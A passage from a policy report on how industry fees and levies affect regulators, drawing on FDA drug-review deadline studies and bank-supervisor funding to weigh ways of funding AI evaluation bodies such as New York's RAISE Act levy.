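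None of the three studies measured the effect of predictable funding separately. The case for it is mostly that teams take a long time to build. GAO warned in 1995 that the law's full effects might not appear for several years, because the FDA had to collect the fees and then hire and train reviewers. But the FDA's fee income also grew, from $28.5 million in 1993 to $149.1 million in 2002, so its funding became larger as well as steadier. UK AISI's four-year budget provides steady funding without fees.

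Deadlines are the easiest part of the user-fee model to copy and to misuse. Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2003 study, later argued that Congress should pay for more reviewers and consider the quality of the process as well as its speed, according to Harvard Magazine (2008). An evaluation body with a deadline and too few people would probably meet it by dropping the slowest tests, such as trials of what a model can do over many hours, and readers of its report might never know that those tests had been planned.

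FDA reviewers who cannot resolve a problem by the due date can refuse the application, but the US center cannot block a model's release. A deadline for finishing tests would therefore put pressure on the center but not on the company. A deadline for publishing results would be safer, because it would limit how long officials could withhold a report and could allow extra time when a developer supplied the model late.

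## What user fees did to safety and to the regulator's judgement

The FDA's deadlines changed the timing of its decisions. In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn presented evidence that the deadlines had also made some of those decisions worse. Carpenter had led the 2003 study of staffing and review times.

One study compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The signs of trouble it measured after approval were withdrawals for safety reasons, new "black-box" warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and cases where the manufacturer stopped selling the drug in one of its dosage forms, such as a capsule.

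### The dispute over the 2008 study

In the original count, 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter disputing them, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

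Researchers usually express such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. The ratio calculated from the published percentages fell from about 5.3 to 3.4 after the correction, so the gap narrowed but did not reverse. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so a few missed warnings could change the size of the gap substantially.

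Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug center, raised a different objection, that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a due date. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal and would hardly set apart a risky minority. Yet only 28 percent of the drugs in the corrected figures fell into the near-deadline group. The most likely explanation is that the researchers measured time from a company's first submission. When the FDA sends an application back and the company resubmits it, the agency has a new due date, and a drug approved on that date would count among the "others".

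The comparison group probably contains many drugs that the FDA reviewed a second time after the company had a chance to fix the problems found in the first round. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) found that only 37 percent of the standard drugs and biologics approved in 2001 were approved after one round. Some of the gap in safety may therefore come from the extra round of review and not from haste in the first.

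### The 2012 follow-up

In a later study with more data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision.

For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the fee law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in the twelfth month under the first fee law, and in the tenth after 1997, when the deadline moved. This pattern is stronger evidence of the deadlines' effect than the median review times, because it shows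 decisions piling up before the deadline and then thinning out.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, whether it had priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same condition, the year, and the company's experience with the FDA.

| Problem after approval | Odds ratio for approval in the last two months | Approximate 95% range |
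|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 9 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | Includes 1 |

The ranges, calculated here from the published standard errors, are wide. The odds of a withdrawal might be anywhere from 1.5 to 30 times as high, and the estimate is this imprecise because the FDA withdraws so few drugs. The result for dosage forms was not statistically significant and appeared only among standard drugs. It was also the weakest of the three measures, because companies drop dosage forms for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. Drugs approved near a deadline also had about 70 percent more safety alerts.

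The researchers matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, and the results held up. But they could match only on what they could measure. If the FDA takes longer to review drugs that look worrying, those drugs will be approved near the deadline more often, and would have had more problems even after an unhurried review. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledged that no observational study can remove this kind of doubt.

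They also suggested how haste might do harm. Reviewers settle a drug's label at the end of the process, and in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described a rush to finish labels. Drugs that faced deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers than drugs that did not. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were even less likely to, though that difference was significant in only one of two models. A drug might deserve approval and still reach doctors with too few warnings. That would fit the results well, since a new black-box warning corrects the label and leaves the drug on sale.

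The incentives also favor speed over caution, because a missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone and could put fee income at risk, while a hasty approval may do no visible harm for years.

### Officials also hurry without fees

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of approvals, more than double the 8.3 percent that an even spread would produce. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and just before major national holidays.

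No law or fee agreement made those dates deadlines. The economists think that regulators hurry to meet internal output targets by familiar calendar dates. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and that the pattern was strongest for the most rushed drugs.

This supports Carpenter's view that hurried decisions tend to be worse. It also weakens the case against fees in particular, because an agency funded entirely by taxes would still face pressure at the end of the year. A publicly funded evaluation body could create the same problem by promising a minister a set number of reports by year-end.

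### Faster reviews and reported side effects

Mary Olson of Tulane University studied whether drugs reviewed faster caused more harm, regardless of where the deadline fell. She looked at 310 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001. Within two years of approval, doctors, patients and others had reported 96,751 serious reactions to them, including 17,797 deaths.

Reviews that were ten months shorter were associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped pay for the research. The average review took 31 months for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, and under 17 months for those approved from 1996. If the relationship held steady over that range, the reduction would correspond to about 17 percent more serious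 reactions.

Olson allowed for how widely people used each drug, but two other problems are harder to remove. First, the FDA reviews the most novel drugs fastest, and both Olson and *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found that these drugs have more side effects anyway. Second, people's willingness to report side effects can change. In Canada, reports rose by 799 percent between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions rose by 107 percent, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. If reporting in the United States was growing in the 1990s, as reviews got shorter, some of the extra side effects may reflect better reporting.

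Even taken at face value, a 12 percent increase in reported reactions does not mean that overall harm rose by 12 percent. Patients also benefited from getting effective drugs ten months earlier, and estimates of the extra years of life by Philipson and colleagues suggest that this benefit was larger than the harm. Carpenter and his co-authors also accepted in 2012 that the deadlines might have been worthwhile on balance.

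### Withdrawals before and after the law

GAO took the simplest approach, and counted how many new drugs the FDA or their makers had withdrawn for safety reasons. It grouped them by year of approval:

| Approved in | Share later withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 5.34% |

The fee law took effect between the second and third rows. The last row has the highest withdrawal rate and the one above it has the lowest, so critics and supporters of fees could each cite a row in their favor. Over the full eight years on each side of the law, the rate rose from 3.10 percent (6 of 193 drugs) to 3.47 percent (9 of 259). At the old rate, about eight of the later drugs would have been withdrawn, so the increase amounts to one drug.

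The FDA told GAO that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase in withdrawals and that small numbers distorted the four-year comparison. GAO agreed that the numbers were small but stood by its conclusion that withdrawals had risen. The FDA had the stronger argument. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had long opposed fees, overstated how well the figures supported that link. Later counts by the FDA and by academic economists found that the share of drugs withdrawn was about the same before and after 1992. In Canada the share also stayed steady across four five-year periods from 1990 to 2009, at 4.2 percent overall.

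Withdrawals are a crude measure for other reasons too. Patients died of liver failure while taking Rezulin, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA had approved safer ones with similar benefits. Raxar left the market after fairly few reports because alternatives already existed. Also, 49 percent of the drugs the FDA approved from 1996 to 1998 were launched first in the United States, so rare side effects that might once have appeared abroad appeared in American patients instead.

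### The 2017 study, and why the results conflict

In a 2017 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues followed, for a median of 11.7 years, 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 black-box warnings and 59 FDA public safety notices (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). About a third of the drugs had at least one. This measure didn't depend on withdrawals alone, which are few, or on patients' reports, which are unreliable.

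Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events, with a 95 percent range of 1.19 to 3.05, according to the abstract on PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. A different team thus found the same pattern as Carpenter, using mostly later approvals and a wider set of events. The effect was smaller than Carpenter's but more believable, because it rests on many more events.

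Downing's team also found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of problems. Olson found more harm after faster reviews, but much of the variation in Olson's data came from the 1990s, when reviews sped up across the agency as it gained staff and cleared its backlog. By Downing's decade, reviews were already short and nearly every drug had a due date, so a drug reviewed in under 200 days was often an easy case, with strong results and few open questions. Within one period, a fast review can therefore be a sign of a good drug, even if pushing the whole agency to go faster adds some risk.

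The two results also overlap for priority drugs. Under the six-month goal, a priority drug approved on its due date took about 183 days, so it would have counted as both a near-deadline approval and a quick review. On Downing's estimates, the two effects would roughly cancel out, leaving the extra risk mainly with standard drugs. Carpenter's 2012 study, however, found that deadlines mattered about equally for both types of drug, and nobody has resolved this disagreement.

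Some recent evidence concerns the FDA's faster routes to approval, which are separate from the fee deadlines. One of these, accelerated approval, is for drugs that treat serious conditions. The FDA grants it based on an early indicator, such as a tumor shrinking, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In Downing's study, drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (January 2026) notes that cancer drugs make up more than 80 percent of these approvals, and that earlier research had found more safety actions for drugs on the faster routes. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, drew a more favorable lesson from a new economics paper.

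Congress and patient groups wanted accelerated approval because some people with fatal illnesses would rather take a poorly understood drug than wait. Companies do not get it by paying a fee, so an accurate account of the FDA's safety record has to treat it as a separate choice from user fees, even though it became common in the same years.

None of the deadline studies covers medical devices. A study like Carpenter's would need to identify which devices the FDA cleared just before a due date and then track recalls and injury reports. The results for drugs might not apply to devices, because most new devices rely on their similarity to one already on sale.

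### Who sets the goals

Capture requires the regulator's priorities or judgement to shift toward the industry's interests. Poor decisions made in a hurry don't prove capture, since a rushed reviewer may have no wish to please the company. The clearest way fees could cause such a shift at the FDA is through the choice of goals.

The record of the current renewal shows that the agency negotiates its goals with the companies that pay its fees, and they have this role because they pay. Congress could set deadlines for an agency without fees, and it often does. In 1988 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency ten years to re-review 700 pesticide ingredients. But the affected firms would have to lobby for such a deadline like everybody else, without the leverage of funding a vital part of the agency's budget.

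The goals have followed companies' interests fairly closely. The first agreement dealt with how quickly the FDA reviewed applications. The 1997 renewal shortened several deadlines and added new ones for meeting with companies and answering their questions. In fiscal 2001 the FDA arranged 1,361 such meetings. A typical one involved 17 reviewers, and a comprehensive meeting could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time.

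Reviewers made that effort partly by giving up training. The FDA recommended about 20 days of training and professional development a year, but reviewers of biologics averaged about 12 in 2000 and 2001, and FDA officials told GAO that staff were giving up training to meet the goals. In an industry survey, the share of companies complaining that reviewers' lack of expertise had delayed an approval rose from 17 percent in 1995 to 27 percent a few years later.

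The goals also had effects that industry did not want. The FDA could meet a deadline by sending the company a letter listing problems with its application, and it did so more often. The share of approved standard applications that needed only one round of review fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. GAO reported that both the agency and the companies attributed the extra rounds to pressure to meet the goals. A company that had paid for a quick decision could end up waiting longer for approval.

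### What the fees may pay for

The 1992 law let the FDA spend fees only on work needed to review applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. Until Congress changed this in 2002, fees helped the FDA get new drugs on sale sooner but could not be used to monitor side effects once the drugs were on the market.

User fees also shifted the FDA's staff toward drug and biologic reviews. Between fiscal 1992 and 2000, the staff working on those reviews grew from 1,277 to 2,346, while staff in the rest of the agency fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The losses affected food safety, generic drugs and medical devices, which had no fees of their own until 2002. The agency inspected device factories less often and stopped routinely inspecting the makers of lower-risk devices.

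GAO identified two causes of this besides the fees themselves. The first was the rule that the FDA must spend a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews before it can use the fees. Officials could not tell until the end of the year whether they had met the minimum, so they deliberately spent more than it required, by a total of about $107 million over nine years. The second was that Congress raised federal pay without giving the FDA the money to cover it, which cost the agency about $250 million between 1994 and 2001.

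Congress was therefore responsible for most of the budget squeeze. The fee law determined where the cuts fell, because it protected one program and left managers to find the savings in others. Congress had set a minimum level of public funding to stop fees from replacing public money, but that minimum ended up pulling public money away from work that companies did not pay for.

In 2002 the drug industry's two main associations agreed that user fees should also pay for safety monitoring after approval. That year's renewal of the fees set aside about $71 million for this over five years, enough to add 100 staff. The staff would monitor most new drugs for two years and riskier ones for three, because officials believed most side effects were discovered in that period.

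Congress went further in 2007 and gave the FDA power to order companies to run safety studies and change their labels. A later study of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in how long the FDA took to first act on a safety problem, although some kinds of action came sooner, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. The damage from ten years of underfunded monitoring may have taken a long time to repair. Or the delay may depend more on how many people must take a drug before a rare side effect becomes visible, which no budget can change much.

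This problem comes directly from fees with a narrow purpose, and a broader law could avoid it. If AI developers paid the US center only for tests before release, the center might soon have a well-staffed release team and hardly anybody studying misuse of the models already on sale.

### Reviewers who leave for industry

FDA reviewers left their jobs more often than people in the same occupations at two other federal health agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). GAO compared the average yearly rates for fiscal 1998 to 2000:

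| Occupation | FDA | CDC | NIH | Whole federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statisticians | 14.1% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Medical officers | 10.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| Microbiologists | 9.3% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Chemists | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

FDA officials explained that drug companies wanted people who understood the review process and paid them more. The agency raised pay by up to 10 percent for about 250 reviewers to persuade them to stay.

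A reviewer who hopes for a job at a company may be reluctant to antagonize it. That reluctance would exist without fees, since the industry would value reviewers' knowledge however Congress paid for them. Fees may have added to departures at the FDA because the goals that came with them increased the workload. But fees also funded extra pay, which could have kept some people from leaving.

The figures do not show whether anyone's career plans affected a decision. They cover only three years, all after the fee law, so they cannot show whether departures rose when the fees began. To test for bias, a researcher would need to compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined industry with those of colleagues who stayed.

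### Habits of cooperation

People who meet often and solve problems together tend to start seeing things in similar ways. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article on the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, argues that six rounds of fee legislation have brought faster reviews and "a more cooperative relationship between agency and industry". It cites the latest agreement, in which the FDA promised new types of meetings and earlier communication with companies.

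Cooperation can help a company learn early that its trial is too small and enlarge it, which gives patients a better-tested drug. But reviewers who have spent years helping to design a program may find it hard to conclude that it has failed. No one has measured how often this happens.

The most direct evidence comes from a 1998 Public Citizen survey of FDA medical reviewers. They reported opposing 27 drugs that the agency had approved in the previous three years, and some said they were kept from presenting unfavorable data. This is serious testimony about the FDA's management but weaker evidence about fees. Supervisors in any agency sometimes overrule staff, sometimes rightly, and Public Citizen had no equivalent survey from before 1992 for comparison.

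Patient groups also pressed the FDA to approve AIDS drugs quickly, and some came to regret it. One activist, whom Carpenter and his co-authors quote from a history of the agency, complained that the campaign had released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked. An agency that took no industry money would still have faced pressure from those patients and their supporters in Congress.

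FDA reviewers cooperate with companies partly because they rely on those companies for trial results, much as AI evaluators rely on developers for early access to models. Fees lead to more meetings and give both sides an interest in the program's survival, but reviewers would need a working relationship with companies even without fees.

### Is the money itself to blame?

Olson's study comes closest to testing whether the source of the money mattered. After she controlled for review speed, the fees had little connection with the number of reported reactions, so any harm seemed to come through the faster reviews. Carpenter's 2003 study of staffing also found no sign that the fee system led the FDA to favor larger and more powerful companies, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003).

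Supporters of user fees have always said that companies pay for a decision, whether or not it is favorable. According to the opening remarks in a congressional hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2002), paying a fee "in no way guarantees approval". An approval does lead to further payments, because companies also owe a yearly fee on marketed drugs. But under the current formula the FDA first sets the program's total fee revenue, so one more approved drug spreads the same sum over more products.

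Industry funding has also spread far beyond the United States. Demasi (2022), an investigative journalist, compared six drug regulators in The BMJ, a British medical journal. As other measures of independence, her table includes the share of outside advisers on Covid-19 vaccines who declared financial conflicts of interest, and whether the regulator routinely receives data on individual trial patients, which lets it check a company's analysis for itself.

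| Regulator | Budget from industry | Vaccine advisers with declared conflicts | Routinely gets patient-level data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 0% | No |
| United States | 65% | Under 10% | Yes |
| Japan | 85% | 75% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 32% | No |
| European Union | 89% | 3% | No |
| Australia | 96% | 50% | No |

The fee shares may not be directly comparable. Fees provide about half of the whole FDA's budget and about three quarters of the cost of reviewing prescription drugs, so the American figure of 65 percent probably covers more than drug review but less than the whole agency. The other figures may also be hard to compare, because the regulators do different work. A regulator that handles only medicines will get a larger share of its income from drug companies than one that also inspects food.

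In the table, regulators that rely more on industry money do not consistently have more conflicted advisers or weaker data collection, as they should if that money steadily weakened their independence. The European agency got 89 percent of its budget from companies, but only 3 percent of its vaccine advisers declared a conflict. Japan's regulator depended on fees almost as much and had the highest share of conflicted advisers, but it collected patient-level data, which Canada, with the lowest fee share, did not. Six agencies are too few to prove anything, and countries may define conflicts differently. Still, the table suggests that a government can take industry's money and keep strict rules on advisers and data, and that taking much less of it does not guarantee strict rules.

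Demasi was more worried by the growth in fees. Fees paid to the FDA rose from about $29 million in 1993 to $884 million in 2016, and the share of the European agency's income that came from fees rose from 20 percent in 1995 to 89 percent, according to The BMJ's *Are drug regulators sufficiently independent from the companies they regulate?*. An agency that gets nearly all its income from one industry would struggle to survive a serious quarrel with it. Even if no quarrel comes, this dependence might make officials cautious in ways that counts of withdrawals or warnings would not show.

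Researchers can study the effect of deadlines by comparing drugs the FDA approved just before a due date with drugs it approved at other times. They have no similar comparison for the effect of industry funding, because the fees, the extra staff and the deadlines were introduced together. Comparing companies that paid with those that were exempt would not help much, since the FDA pools the fees and reviews both kinds of application under the same goals. Several studies from different teams and countries therefore support the case against tight deadlines, while the case against industry funding itself still depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

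## Levies set by law: banks, nuclear plants, consumer finance and online platforms

Drug companies pay the FDA in return for a decision by a certain date, which is how its deadlines began. Companies get nothing in return for a levy, so a levy might let a government collect money from industry without having to meet similar deadlines.

Lietzan (2023), in *Draft Report on User Fees*, cites a ticket to Yellowstone National Park and a postage stamp as classic user fees because each buys the payer something specific. A firm owes a levy, by contrast, because it belongs to a group named in the law. It has not applied for anything, and the payment does not buy it a review or a deadline.

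The amount follows the public body's costs. In the simplest version, each firm pays the same share of the body's budget as its share of the industry:

firm's bill = body's budget × (firm's size ÷ combined size of all the firms)

If a levy divides a body's annual cost of $20 million among firms by their share of the industry's assets, a firm with 30 percent owes $6 million, however often the body examined it that year. A government can instead fix a rate, such as a set number of cents per thousand dollars of assets. The body's income then rises and falls with the industry, whereas under the first method the remaining firms pay more when one leaves.

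The two kinds of charge also need different enforcement. A park can turn away a visitor who hasn't bought a ticket, but if a supervisor stopped examining a bank that hadn't paid, the bank would benefit. GAO notes that agencies cannot always withhold a service until they are paid and may need other ways to collect.

Regulators commonly get money from industry. Half of those surveyed by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, are funded only by fees, an arrangement especially common among water regulators. The OECD does not consider any one source of funding right in every case, and advises governments to consider how volatile the market is.

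### What a national bank owes

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, charters and supervises national banks. More than 95 percent of its $1.1 billion revenue came from the firms it oversees, according to a 2021 American Banker column, *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*.

Every six months, the OCC withdraws the charge directly from each bank's account. It bases the charge on the bank's assets, then adjusts it for the bank's condition, which examiners rate from 1 (soundest) to 5. A rating of 3 adds 50 percent, and a 4 or 5 doubles the charge. A smaller bank in a group that owns several national banks gets 12 percent off.

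The OCC is cutting its rates by 25 percent for 2027, according to its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*. A sound bank with less than $250 billion in assets that owed $1 million for the first half of 2026 would owe $750,000 for the first half of 2027 if its assets stayed the same. With a rating of 3 it would owe $1.125 million, and with a 4 or 5 it would owe $1.5 million.

The surcharge is easy to defend, since troubled banks take up more of examiners' time. It also means the OCC collects more from a bank after giving it a bad rating, so the formula itself doesn't reward leniency.

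The OCC gave two reasons for the 2027 cut. Its surplus had been growing faster than its budget needed, and lower rates would help "encourage new entrants to the federal banking system". The first reason fits how a levy ought to work, with charges kept in line with costs. The second looks more like competing for customers, and it makes sense only because banks can choose whether to join the federal system. The OCC had already cut its rates in September 2025, according to its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025).

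### Banks that can choose their supervisor

A bank in the United States can get its charter from the OCC or from a state. By choosing a charter and deciding whether to join the Federal Reserve System, a bank in effect picks its regulator (Rosen, 2005). A state-chartered bank answers to its state supervisor and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

State examination fees are usually lower than the OCC's, partly because the states share the work with the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, which don't charge for examinations, according to Bank Director's *Is the Grass Greener*. A bank that converts to a state charter has to pay application and legal fees first, but should save money in the long run. If it leaves the OCC in the first half of a six-month billing period, it gets half of that period's charge back.

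Every national bank must pay the levy, but a bank can stop being a national bank. American Banker argued that this could compromise the OCC's independence, because a bank that dislikes a tough decision can switch to another regulator. It quoted a 2017 GAO report that raised the same concern, that regulators may feel pressure to favor firms in order to attract and keep them.

During the subprime mortgage boom of the early 2000s, the OCC let national banks avoid state laws against predatory lending, which gave banks a reason to switch to a national charter. John Hawke, then the comptroller, acknowledged in 2002 that he was concerned about losing market share. He called the power to override state laws an advantage of a federal charter and said, "I'm not the least bit ashamed to promote it." According to Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the OCC received over 2,700 comment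 letters when it proposed two rules in 2003 to override more state law, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules. Kwak thought the Office of Thrift Supervision, a since-abolished regulator of savings banks, was perhaps worse, since it appeared to court fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation.

The OCC has also expanded into new industries under comptrollers from both parties. It announced in 2016 that it would consider special charters for financial technology firms, and by 2021 it had approved two cryptocurrency platforms as national trust banks. From September 2027 it will collect charges from issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. A comptroller might favor these moves on the merits, but an agency funded by a levy gains payers whenever it widens its jurisdiction. A levy-funded AI tester would have the same reason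 to interpret its definition of a covered developer broadly.

### Does the choice make supervisors lenient?

Economists have disagreed for decades about the effects of competition between supervisors. In a 2002 OCC working paper on charter switching, Gary Whalen wrote that some expected it to make regulation more efficient, while others expected "competition in laxity".

The best evidence for laxity comes from Rezende (2014), *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*. Banks got better ratings after they switched charters, and the effect was large for switches from state to national charters and from national to state. Because a bank might switch when its business is already improving, Rezende used the fees that chartering authorities charge to account for this. A bank that moves because the other charter is cheaper has not necessarily become sounder, so a better rating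 afterwards probably reflects the new supervisor.

Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. This suggests the new ratings were too generous, and that the old supervisors had not simply been too harsh. Rezende concluded that the pattern fits regulators competing for banks by rating newcomers more kindly than similar banks they already supervise.

On the other side, Rosen found in *Is Three a Crowd* that regulators seemed to specialize, so a bank changing its strategy could improve its results by moving to one that suited it. Some banks also switched regulators to get away from examiners who put little effort into their work. Rosen's and Rezende's findings could both be true if some banks move to find a more competent supervisor and others to find a softer one. But Rezende's result is more worrying for a body whose job is to warn the public, because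 inflated ratings hide the cases that matter most.

Neither study isolates the effect of depending on the money. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines that effect directly, but it had not appeared in a journal by August 2025, when Manela's website listed it under "Not so working papers".

### Two examiners, one bank

The most influential study of leniency, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks under the same rules. The two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. Because a bank doesn't choose whose turn it is, a steady gap in the ratings has to come mostly from the examiners.

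Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners and downgraded banks almost twice as often, according to the 2013 version of a paper by Agarwal and colleagues. According to an earlier version, banks reported more bad loans, larger capital cushions and lower profits under federal examiners, and bank failures were more common in states with more lenient supervisors.

In an early version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the gap to industry capture and to the characteristics of supervisory staff. The association of state bank supervisors sent them comments on the working paper in March 2012 (CSBS 2012). In the published version, the economists mainly attributed the gap to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy, where closing or restricting a bank does visible damage. They found no evidence that self-interest, such as the hope of a job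 at a bank, was behind the leniency.

The study does not prove that fees make examiners lenient. States charge banks for examinations and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not, but state and federal examiners also differ in how close they are to local politics and business, and the study cannot separate these influences from fees. It also leaves out the OCC, the federal supervisor that depends most on its banks for funding, because the OCC examines national banks alone and there is no second rating to compare. The study therefore leaves open whether examiners with a national outlook and industry-funded salaries would behave more like state examiners or FDIC examiners.

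The leniency is well enough established for other researchers to build on. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a set of research slides, estimates the effect of stricter supervision in a crisis by comparing banks according to whose turn in the rotation it was to examine them early in the global financial crisis, which was close to random. The slides also show that supervisors nearly always know a bank is in trouble before it closes and usually have to decide when to act, which is why the examiners' attitude matters.

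The FDIC's funding suggests a way to charge a levy with less competition among supervisors. The FDIC collects insurance premiums from all American banks, whichever agency is their main supervisor, so a bank cannot avoid paying by changing supervisors. A switch can still lower the premium, because the amount depends partly on supervisors' ratings. An AI evaluation body would also need a charge that developers cannot avoid, because they can already work with one evaluator and leave out another, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. If UK AISI had depended on payments from the developers that worked with it, it could have lost income as well as access. It would have kept that income under a levy owed by every large developer, whoever tests its models.

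### Who pays, and who decides what to spend

A levy settles where the money comes from but leaves open whether the body may spend it without asking. The Congressional Research Service (2017) described how this varies among American financial regulators. Congress sets the budgets of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversee financial markets, while the other regulators set their own. With the nuclear regulator and the US center added, the arrangements look like this:

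| | Congress sets the budget | The body sets its own budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry pays** | SEC, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | OCC, FDIC |
| **Others pay** | CFTC, the US center | Federal Reserve, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, so taxpayers bear little of the cost. But Congress still appropriates the money each year, so a late budget can interrupt the commission's funding, which is why it had to plan furloughs for the 2025 shutdown. A levy on AI developers designed the same way would give the US center more money but do little for its continuity.

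Congress has sometimes gone further and given bodies permanent authority to collect and spend money without another vote. GAO pointed out that Congress then loses a regular occasion for oversight, the yearly appropriation. Some of these bodies also report less than federal agencies do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created to oversee auditors, had no deadline for publishing its financial statements.

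But Congress has other ways to hold a body to account besides an annual vote on its funding. The financial regulators still had to report to Congress and testify on request, GAO could audit them, the Senate confirmed their leaders, and Congress could overturn their rules. A law that gave an evaluation body its own income could include the same checks, so the choice between independent funding and accountability is less stark than arguments about the power of the purse can suggest.

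### The consumer bureau: money that someone has to request

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects the customers of banks and other lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap set by law. It does not depend on fees from the firms it supervises or on a yearly appropriation. On paper, this is about as much financial independence as an American agency can have, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

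Congress lowered the cap in 2025. The Trump administration also tried to stop requesting money for the bureau, and the dispute went to court. The bureau's funding was designed to protect it from an unfriendly Congress and from the firms it oversees, but the bureau receives money only when its own leadership requests it, so the protection works only if that leadership wants the bureau funded.

A levy can have the same weakness. The OCC sets its own rates, and a comptroller who wanted a smaller agency could cut them repeatedly without a vote in Congress. The risk is more immediate for the US center because the commerce secretary chooses its director and NIST decides its share of the budget. To protect the center with money from outside appropriations, Congress would have to fix the amount and payment date in law and require the transfer even if nobody requests it. An unfriendly director could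 still leave the money unspent, so Congress would also have to specify what work the center must do with it.

### Online platforms: a fight over the formula

The European Commission's annual fee on the largest online platforms is a levy because the platforms did not ask to be supervised. EU law caps the fee. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had set it, and the EU's General Court ruled in their favor in September 2025.

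A firm that objects to a levy will most naturally challenge the calculation because, unlike a firm that pays a user fee, it has received no service that it could call late or badly done. Firms also have more reason to sue when only a few of them pay the levy, because a change in the formula can move a large part of the cost from one company to another. New York's levy on AI developers will fall on a similarly short list of large companies with good lawyers. A legislature can reduce the risk of lawsuits by specifying in the law, before the first invoice goes out, how to measure size, treat loss-making firms and divide the total.

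## Charging AI developers: what is law, what is proposed, and a worked example

New York's levy on large AI developers, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state's Department of Financial Services to charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act, but it gives no formula for calculating the shares. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

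### New York's assessment

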